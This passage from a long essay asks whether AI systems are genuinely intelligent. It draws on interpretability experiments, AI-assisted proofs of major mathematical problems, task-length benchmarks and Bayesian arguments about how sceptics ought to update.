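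In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes had failed. The network predicts both players' moves, and they found that it represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single linear probe can't identify black discs on every turn. When the researchers probed for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black and white, a linear probe worked, and they could change the predicted moves simply by adding to and subtracting from the network's activity.

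Later studies extended the result to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer network. One layer has little capacity to replay a game move by move, so that network probably computed much of the board using shortcuts.

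### Steps that the model doesn't write down

Othello is a small game with exact rules, and the network only predicted moves. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximation of the model that was easier to read, because its parts often corresponded to recognisable concepts, and traced which parts contributed to an answer. They then tested their explanations by intervening on the model itself.

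Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, and tracing its internal activity suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model seemed to have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, although it also had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

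In another experiment, the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it, even though it produces one token at a time. The first line of the poem ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

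The model added numbers in a less familiar way. To add 36 and 59, it used one route to estimate the answer at about 92. A second route had in effect stored the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's accounts of addition, and separately learned how to add. A model's description of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

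People also misreport how they reach their answers, so this doesn't show that the model wasn't reasoning. Lindsey's team said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a more serious limitation, because their best cases show what the model can do but not how often.

### Replacing the spider with an ant

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a broader study. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did so. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated

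$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> is the activity at layer ℓ when the model processes token *t*, and *h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> is the activity at the last layer, at that token or a later one. The fraction is a slope that measures how much a small change in *h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> shifts *h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub>, and 𝔼 means the average over 1,000 pieces of text. The researchers used these slopes to find, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of activity that tends to make the model output that word, now or later.

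They could then swap one concept for another. If the activity contains 5 units of the "spider" pattern and 1 of the "ant" pattern, the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything else unchanged. When they asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. After they swapped in "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

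On 50 questions that required an unstated middle step like this one, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, as it should if the model finds the animal first and then the number of legs. If the animal swap had instead worked because the "spider" pattern already contains a bit of "8" and the "ant" pattern a bit of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

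For longer problems such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represented the result of each step in order, with 21, 42 and 49 appearing at successively later layers. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model planned to end a line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word with "light", it wrote "the morning light", so the planned ending had affected the word before it.

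Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different operations could use the same concept. They replaced the concept "France" with "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps were most reliable for countries and least for numbers.

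In some tasks, the model didn't use these concepts. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model handled a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, so it evidently had another way of using the information. Removing the ten strongest concepts at each token barely affected simple tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. But removing them across enough layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Performance on school mathematics fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read its earlier steps.

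The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, but the study takes no position on whether models feel anything. Anthropic was studying its own products, so outside checks matter. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded to the study at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Patrick Butlin, one of the commentators, and three colleagues wrote that the study gives strong evidence of a special set of concepts available for reasoning and report. They were less sure that these concepts form a single workspace, because separate mechanisms might make different concepts available.

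Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the work on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He reproduced several results, including those on translation, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. He thought this might be due to errors in his experiments or to the weaker model. In his test of two-step facts, swapping in the answer directly worked better than swapping the middle step, which he attributed to the questions being too easy. The patterns for France and Paris may be so closely related that a model can get from champagne to Paris by combining a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, without identifying the country. Nanda still found the main claim convincing, in part because this explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's results on timing.

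### Predicting planets without gravity

A model can also predict well without finding the law behind what it predicts. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the paths of planets in a large number of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation:

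$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, and on the distance between them, *r*. (*G* is a constant.) Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

Vafa and his colleagues then trained the network a little further, to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found complicated formulas that made no physical sense, and different ones for different samples of solar systems. A network that relied on Newton's law should have learned the new task easily. When they repeated the procedure with a simple learner that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law.

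A planet's path, however, reveals its acceleration much better than its mass. A heavy planet and a light one can follow almost the same orbit, though the heavy one needs a greater force. This might explain why a formula got the masses wrong, but it explains less well why the formulas changed from sample to sample. The experiment also tested how the network learned a new task, so the network could have contained something like the law in a form that further training didn't use. Still, the most natural reading is that the network had learned ways of extending orbits that worked for the orbits it was trained on. Theorems that competent agents must learn a model of their world don't rule this out, because they apply to agents that pursue goals, and the network only made predictions.

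Babylonian astronomers also predicted the positions of planets without a theory of gravity, using arithmetical rules, and nobody concludes that they weren't intelligent. But their rules couldn't have predicted how a dropped stone falls, whereas Newton's law covers both the stone and the planets. The network's failure therefore matters if we expect a learning system to make discoveries like Newton's. The experiment used one type of network and one kind of training data, so it doesn't show that every learning system would fail.

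### Many small rules

Some researchers think that networks generally learn a large collection of local rules of thumb instead of one coherent model. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such rules in the Othello network. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4 and C4 now belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, because the move might have trapped discs in a different direction. But many overlapping rules, each adding a little evidence, can identify the state of the board correctly nearly every time.

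Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported something similar for language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found individual units that responded to simple features of a sum, such as whether the answer fell in a certain range. Each unit made some answers a little more likely, and together they usually made the correct answer the most likely. The two routes that Claude used to add 36 and 59 fit this description.

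This view is compatible with the finding that the Othello network represents a board. The rules of thumb describe how the network updates that board. The two views differ more in their predictions about how a model performs when circumstances change. A model that relied on stored rules about last digits, for example, would make the kind of mistakes GPT-4 made in base nine.

Another paper by Vafa and colleagues, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), shows why this matters in practice. They trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York, and it learned to give valid routes almost every time. But when they reconstructed the street map that its directions implied, many of the streets did not exist and some were physically impossible. Its accuracy fell sharply when they forced it to take detours, which a driver with even a rough map of Manhattan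 can usually manage.

People's knowledge is often patchy too. In experiments around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew it continuing to curve, though it goes straight. We still consider those students intelligent, so having some inconsistent rules can't be enough to rule out intelligence. A system's intelligence depends more on how much of its knowledge is patchy and whether it can notice and repair the gaps. The experiments described here hardly test whether it can notice and repair them.

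### Why a lookup table can't explain the results

Block's machine never identifies the animal as a spider, so there is no intermediate result to replace with "ant". Editing its list might produce a different stored reply, but there is no reason to expect that reply to be the right number of legs for an ant. The Othello network's sensible predictions for impossible boards are just as hard to explain by a list of games. These findings are far more probable if the models compute intermediate results than if they only retrieve whole answers, so they are strong evidence that the models do more than retrieve.

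Models may still use some lookup. Claude apparently stored the fact that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and children memorise such facts too. Combining stored facts to reach an answer that isn't stored goes beyond lookup. Researchers have found clear cases of this, but they don't know how common it is. Gurnee and colleagues' concepts accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and their swaps often failed. Some may have failed because the model represented a concept in a way that doesn't correspond to a single word, and others because it reached the answer by a different route.

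The "richness" that Block found missing from his machine plausibly includes intermediate results that a system can use for several purposes, though he might reasonably want more coherence than the taxi network had. Searle could accept all these findings without changing his mind, because the man in his room might write the Chinese character for "spider" on his scratch paper while working out the correct answer and still not know what it meant.

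## Have AI systems done original work?

Researchers can ask a model a question that nobody has answered to test whether it does more than retrieve answers. The model can't copy an answer that doesn't exist, so they don't need to look inside it. But before we call the result the machine's original work, we need to know that it is correct and really new, and how much of it came from people.

Showing that a result is new is harder than it sounds. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that he marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful but not original work.

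### From school exams to open problems

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's researchers celebrated about five years ago when a model scored 55 per cent on a set of arithmetic word problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 contestants won.

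FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is much harder. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems, and the hardest group, Tier 4, is research-level. The best model scored about 5 per cent on Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a version that Epoch had corrected after finding errors. The corrections explain little of the rise, because even if half the original answers had been wrong, a model that could solve every problem would still have scored about 50 per cent.

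But somebody already knew the answers to all these problems, so solving them isn't original work in the strict sense. FrontierMath problems also require only a final answer, and a model can sometimes reach one without being able to prove it.

Open problems don't have this limitation. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's list of ten results, which an early version of Astra produced for about $2,000 of computing in total. One was Erdős's problem 183. If we give every pair of guests at a large enough party one of *k* colours, some three guests must have the same colour for all three of their pairs. Guaranteeing this takes six guests with two colours and 17 with three. Erdős asked how fast the number of guests needed grows as we add colours. OpenAI said its model had proved that the number eventually outgrows 10<sup>*k*</sup>, 100<sup>*k*</sup>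 and every other exponential of this kind. OpenAI also tried other major problems and failed, according to its researcher Noam Brown.

### How a computer checks a proof

Checking a long proof can take experts months or years, so AI companies now often release proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes out every step, and a small program checks that each one follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An invalid argument fails this check, however persuasive it is.

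Lean can't check whether a theorem is stated as intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "two whole numbers" instead of "two primes". Lean will accept a trivial proof, and the original problem will remain open.

The most thoroughly checked of the major AI results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, that estimate can't be off by more than about 550, and similarly tight limits apply however far we count.

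On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them come with proofs that they can't accept a false one.

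This is better evidence of correctness than most published theorems have, since journals usually rely on a few referees, but it isn't official acceptance. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By December, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the proof.

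### Claims with weaker support

OpenAI had announced another famous result on 8 September. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2, \quad x(0) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

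The larger *x* is, the faster it grows. It reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it has no value at time 1. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that a fluid in three dimensions can do something similar. In their proof, an outside force stirs the fluid, which the prize rules allow.

The Lean code compiled, and few mathematicians think the result is wrong, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI also published a 166-page paper, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that OpenAI's paper and the code don't match. In at least one place, the paper makes a stronger claim than the code proves. So the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge,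 who led a study of the mismatch, still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

In November, Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster claimed to have proved a blowup with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not yet released a file of numerical data for a key step, so nobody else could fully check their proof.

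In its largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, but these figures don't give a success rate, because a family can include several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. Many of the proofs come with Lean code. OpenAI warns that some of the others may contain errors, and its outside advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

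One of these manuscripts claims a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the function has no zeros beyond a line further to the right. Alpöge's theorem implies this, so the claim is true even if the manuscript's argument has a mistake.

Later in October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another prize problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders can't give much weight to a proof they haven't seen, though OpenAI's record in mathematics is some reason to take the claim seriously.

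### Whose ideas were they?

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who thought of it. Alpöge has said that he directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of the subject. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

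We mostly have to rely on his account of how they divided the work, and he isn't neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which floated on the stock market that week. But he can't have done all of the work himself. The collaboration lasted about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so they averaged some 400,000 lines of code a day. Much of that code is probably routine, so we can't tell from the amount who had the best ideas.

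Early reviewers say that a central idea of the proof is to apply methods from the Weil conjectures, a related set of theorems, to the ordinary whole numbers. Mathematicians had hoped to do this for decades, but knowing that an approach might work is very different from making it work. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem using a connection that other mathematicians had found, and nobody calls his proof unoriginal, though a sceptic could say of him, as of Claude, that he only recombined what people already knew.

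OpenAI's agents may have had help from unpublished work on the Navier–Stokes problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises Buckmaster's account. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication, and that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't have influenced the system even through training.

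Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's agents benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, so the Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of originality than it first appears. Even if the drafts didn't leak, OpenAI may have learned from the rumours which problems were ready to be solved. On the other hand, Buckmaster and Alpöge had relied heavily on Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the ideas in their drafts may have come from a model.

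OpenAI claims the least human help for the October manuscripts. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But it didn't publish the prompts, and a prompt can contain a lot of help, such as the key step of a proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that until others can replicate the results, people should treat such claims "as unverified" (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). One of Astra's ten earlier results, the existence of non-sofic groups, has been partially replicated. thezvi reports that two other models have since proved it in their ordinary chat interfaces, though it must have been easier for them because people already knew that such groups exist.

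Several mathematicians also complained that they had learned very little from the Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. If the model couldn't distinguish between them, its understanding would have a serious gap. But the model may have written for a proof checker instead of a reader, and many human mathematicians also write badly.

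### Science without a proof checker

Mukunda (2026) points out in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that mathematics has rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers, which suits automatic scoring in training. Most research isn't like this, so success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields.

One of the few direct tests suggests that he has a point. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may be unusually hard to please. Still, the agents could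 do the engineering but fell short on the judgement needed to make the work worth publishing, which is roughly what we would expect if they had learned mainly from tasks with automatic scoring.

The machine's contribution is also harder to separate from other people's when there is no formal proof to examine. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude can be credited only with what the group had not told it. This problem did not arise with the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody is known to have had a proof to share.

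### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something other than originality. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, lets a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. A curve of this kind has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

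Here *P*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon means that the model would fail at half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so we couldn't rely on it for two days' work. The model may finish such tasks much sooner than a person would. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have clear criteria for success, so a model might have a much shorter horizon on messier work.

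METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have now reached that range. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length, but it has very few that take people more than a day or two. If a model attempts five such tasks, solving three instead of two could move the estimate by many hours. The most recent estimates therefore show that the horizon is long, but they don't reliably measure its length.

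How long a task takes is a poor guide to its originality, because copying out a telephone directory can take much longer than having a new idea.

### Does breadth amount to general intelligence?

In their February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued from the whole range of things that models can do. They define general intelligence as "having sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", as quoted by Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Breadth means abilities in many areas, such as language, mathematics and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

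1. A system has general intelligence if its abilities are about as broad and deep as those of a clear case, such as a person.
2. No person is perfect or good at everything, so we shouldn't demand this of a machine.
3. Language models do well across many areas, and some can pass the Turing test.
4. So some language models have human-level general intelligence.

The second premise is right, and critics often forget it. The weakest step is from the third premise to the conclusion, because it treats success on a sample of tasks as evidence of a whole range of abilities. This inference works for people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can do research mathematics can almost certainly learn a new card game or notice that a plan isn't working. Models' abilities are more uneven, so we learn less about the rest from any one of them. Chen and his colleagues could answer by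 testing the other abilities directly, and each success would strengthen their case. But "sufficient" would still be vague, so people could agree about every test result and disagree about whether the results were enough.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and his colleagues confuse "statistical approximation" with intelligence. They argue first that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable performance in new situations, and that models that do well on benchmarks often do worse when conditions change slightly. Their second main argument, which Block also made, is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite an experiment from the 1960s in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they hadn't seen before. They also cite a study in which people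 and language models often agreed about how reliable news sources were, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently.

Their first point is good, and researchers can test it. Their second shows only that behaviour alone doesn't prove that a model is intelligent. To conclude that the model isn't intelligent, they would need a further premise, that no process of statistical approximation can be intelligent, and they don't argue for it. It is also unclear what a model is approximating when it helps to prove a theorem that nobody had proved, since there was no human proof to approximate.

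Their two points are also in tension. They give Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original standard for general intelligence, but under that definition, the process behind an agent's success doesn't matter. It is hard to hold models to that standard while objecting to judging them by behaviour.

They also cite economic evidence, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, and even a brilliant mathematician might not raise productivity.

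Salvaggio rejects the view, which he calls functionalism, that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. (Philosophers usually call that behaviourism. Functionalists care about what a system's internal states do, so they can agree with Block that a giant lookup table isn't intelligent.) Salvaggio argues that engineers built language models to produce the signs we treat as evidence of thought, and that it is therefore circular to use those signs to judge whether the models think.

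This argument is persuasive for conversation, since training on human writing and ratings would make a model sound thoughtful whether or not it could think. It is weakest when extended to everything a model does. Developers can train a model to write proofs that look convincing, but the proof checker Lean will reject them unless they are valid. Salvaggio partly accepts this, since he says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes, and the same is true of proving theorems.

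He also says that people who use a language model are engaging with an abstraction of their own thoughts, and that the model's apparent powers don't come from within it. That is hard to believe of the Riemann proof, because the man who wrote the prompts hasn't yet mastered parts of it. His objection is much stronger for tasks where it matters who is speaking. A lonely person may want comfort from someone who knows what loneliness is like, and a model can't provide that just by finding the right words.

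## How much should progress change a sceptic's mind?

If a sceptic reads that a learning system has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, how far she should change her mind depends on how sure she was before and on how surprising the result would be if she were right. Once she has put numbers on these, she can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying her prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Most of the disagreement is about which numbers are reasonable.

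### Small steps and shared causes

Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that no learning system can be intelligent, so her odds are 9 to 1. Researchers give a new system a test. If she is wrong, she thinks it will pass with probability 0.9. If she is right, she still gives it 0.6, because a system with no intelligence might have seen similar questions or found a shortcut. It passes, and her new odds are

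$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.6}{0.9} = \frac{6}{1}$$

which is a belief of about 86 per cent. She has hardly moved, and she has made no mistake. If the system had failed, her odds would have risen to 36 to 1, or 97 per cent.

Small steps add up, however. Each further pass multiplies her odds by two thirds, so ten independent passes would bring her belief down to about 13 per cent. If she called each result weak and went back to 90 per cent every time, she would badly underestimate their combined effect, even though each result is weak on its own.

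But real passes are far from independent. The systems may share a design and much of their training data, and the tests may share a weakness. In the extreme case, a shortcut that works on one test works on all ten, so ten passes count as one and she should stay at 86 per cent. If the tests fell into three groups, each with its own shortcut, she should be at 73 per cent. So she may learn less from an eleventh exam than from an experiment that changes a network's internal activity, because a shortcut that works on exams might not work there.

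Suppose she had said before the test that a pass was only 5 per cent likely if she was right. A single pass would then cut her odds to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent, about the same as seven independent passes did before. In return, a failure would raise her belief to 99 per cent, higher than if she had said 60 per cent. She can't use the 5 per cent when the machine fails and the 60 per cent when it passes.

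Enthusiasts' forecasts should be judged the same way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, complains that for a quarter of a century people have told him the problems would be solved "next year with a little bit more data". How much this counts against them depends on how confident they were. Suppose we start with even odds between "AGI has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year" and "AGI will never arrive". Twenty-five years without AGI lower the probability of the first theory only to 38 per cent. If the first theory had instead given AGI a 50 per cent chance each year, its probability would fall to 11 per cent after three years. The blogger Scott Alexander does a similar calculation in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, about warnings that sending a new weapon to Ukraine might lead Russia to use a nuclear one.

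### Blaming the test

A sceptic who thinks machine learning can't produce real intelligence can predict that a machine will fail a test only if she also assumes that passing requires intelligence. Philosophers call this kind of assumption an auxiliary hypothesis. If the machine passes, she learns that her view and her assumption can't both be true, but not which one is false.

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains how probability theory divides the blame. He uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

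$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\;P(h)$$

Here *h* is her view, *a* is the assumption about the test and *d* is the pass. *P*(*a* | *h*) is how much she trusts the test, supposing her view is right. The formula treats a pass as impossible if *h* and *a* are both true and certain otherwise. If she starts at 90 per cent and trusts the test at 40 per cent, she ends at 84 per cent. If she trusts it at 95 per cent, she ends at 31. These are close to the 86 and 33 per cent above, because her estimates of 60 and 5 per cent were really measures of her distrust of the test. (They differ slightly because she allowed that an intelligent system might fail.)

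Gershman's main point is that a person can rationally keep a belief after a failed prediction. When astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory implied, Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it didn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

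Under the formula, an excuse fully protects a belief only if the replacement assumption makes the result certain. "The test was contaminated" often does not, because a system can see a question in training and still get it wrong. If the sceptic thinks a flawed test would pass an unintelligent system only half of the time, the probability of a pass on her view is 0.3 instead of 0.6, and a pass lowers her confidence in that view to 75 per cent.

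The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect the core of a theory with a belt of replaceable assumptions. In Gershman's summary of his view, science progresses through a series of theories that add new predictions, some of which come true. Lakatos called a series of repairs degenerating if it only explained facts after they were discovered. Karl Popper was stricter, writing in a passage quoted in *Circuits and Synapses* that an ad hoc rescue always lowers a theory's scientific status. Lakatos's standard suits Neptune better, since astronomers could use that repair to work out where to point their telescopes. *When Rituals Fail* gives a contrasting example. When a ritual fails to bring rain, believers may say that somebody must have broken a taboo. If they look for a broken taboo only when it stays dry, they will never find out that the ritual doesn't work.

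Blaming a model's high score on contamination, meaning that test answers leaked into its training data, can be right, like Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, or wrong, like his prediction of the planet Vulcan. If it is right, the model should do worse on new questions of the same kind. Some small models did worse on new school word problems, but GPT-4o did not. A sceptic who kept blaming leaked answers for GPT-4o's score would be like Le Verrier, who died convinced that Vulcan existed.

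Some sceptical views seem untestable. *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* suggests that a theory can look that way merely because nobody has spelled out the assumptions that would connect it to an observation. It is useful to ask in-principle sceptics for those assumptions. Someone who follows Searle, for example, could say which physical processes produce understanding and how we would recognise them in a chip.

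### Did the task ever need intelligence?

Sceptics can also save the belief by saying that the task never needed intelligence. People in AI have complained about this for decades and call it the AI effect. In her 1979 history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, critics said it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's version of the complaint was that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

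Alexander describes a recent version of this pattern in *My Bet* (2022). Someone releases an impressive AI. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at some trivial tasks and argues that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and critics find slightly less trivial tasks that it can't do. In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 problems Marcus had used to show GPT-3's limitations. This could look like pure evasion, since the critics only decide that a task was easy after a machine has done it.

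But people can also learn what a task requires by watching a machine do it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed that searching through huge numbers of positions was enough, and Hofstadter said he had been wrong about chess. His reason didn't depend on wanting to protect a belief, because anyone could see how the program worked and that it did nothing except play chess. Knowing how it worked would not have been enough on its own, since brains have a mechanism too.

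When a sceptic revises her view of what a test shows, we can tell whether she is honestly learning or evading by whether she accepts the consequences. Suppose she now says that an unintelligent system would pass the test with probability 0.9, the same as an intelligent one. Then either a pass or a failure would leave her confidence at 90 per cent. If she dismisses GPT-4's success on Marcus's problems as evidence, she must also dismiss GPT-3's failure on them. She can fairly object that Marcus had published the problems, so GPT-4 might have trained on them, but she must then predict that it would fail on close variants.

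A sceptic should also count how often she has been wrong about which tasks need intelligence. If she first chose chess, then translation, then Olympiad mathematics, she isn't good at picking such tasks. She should trust her next choice less, so a machine's success or failure at it should change her mind less. If she stopped trusting her choices entirely, no performance could count for or against her view.

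Enthusiasts also shift the standard for AGI, by lowering it. According to R&D World, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had already arrived, but he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

### The case for standing firm

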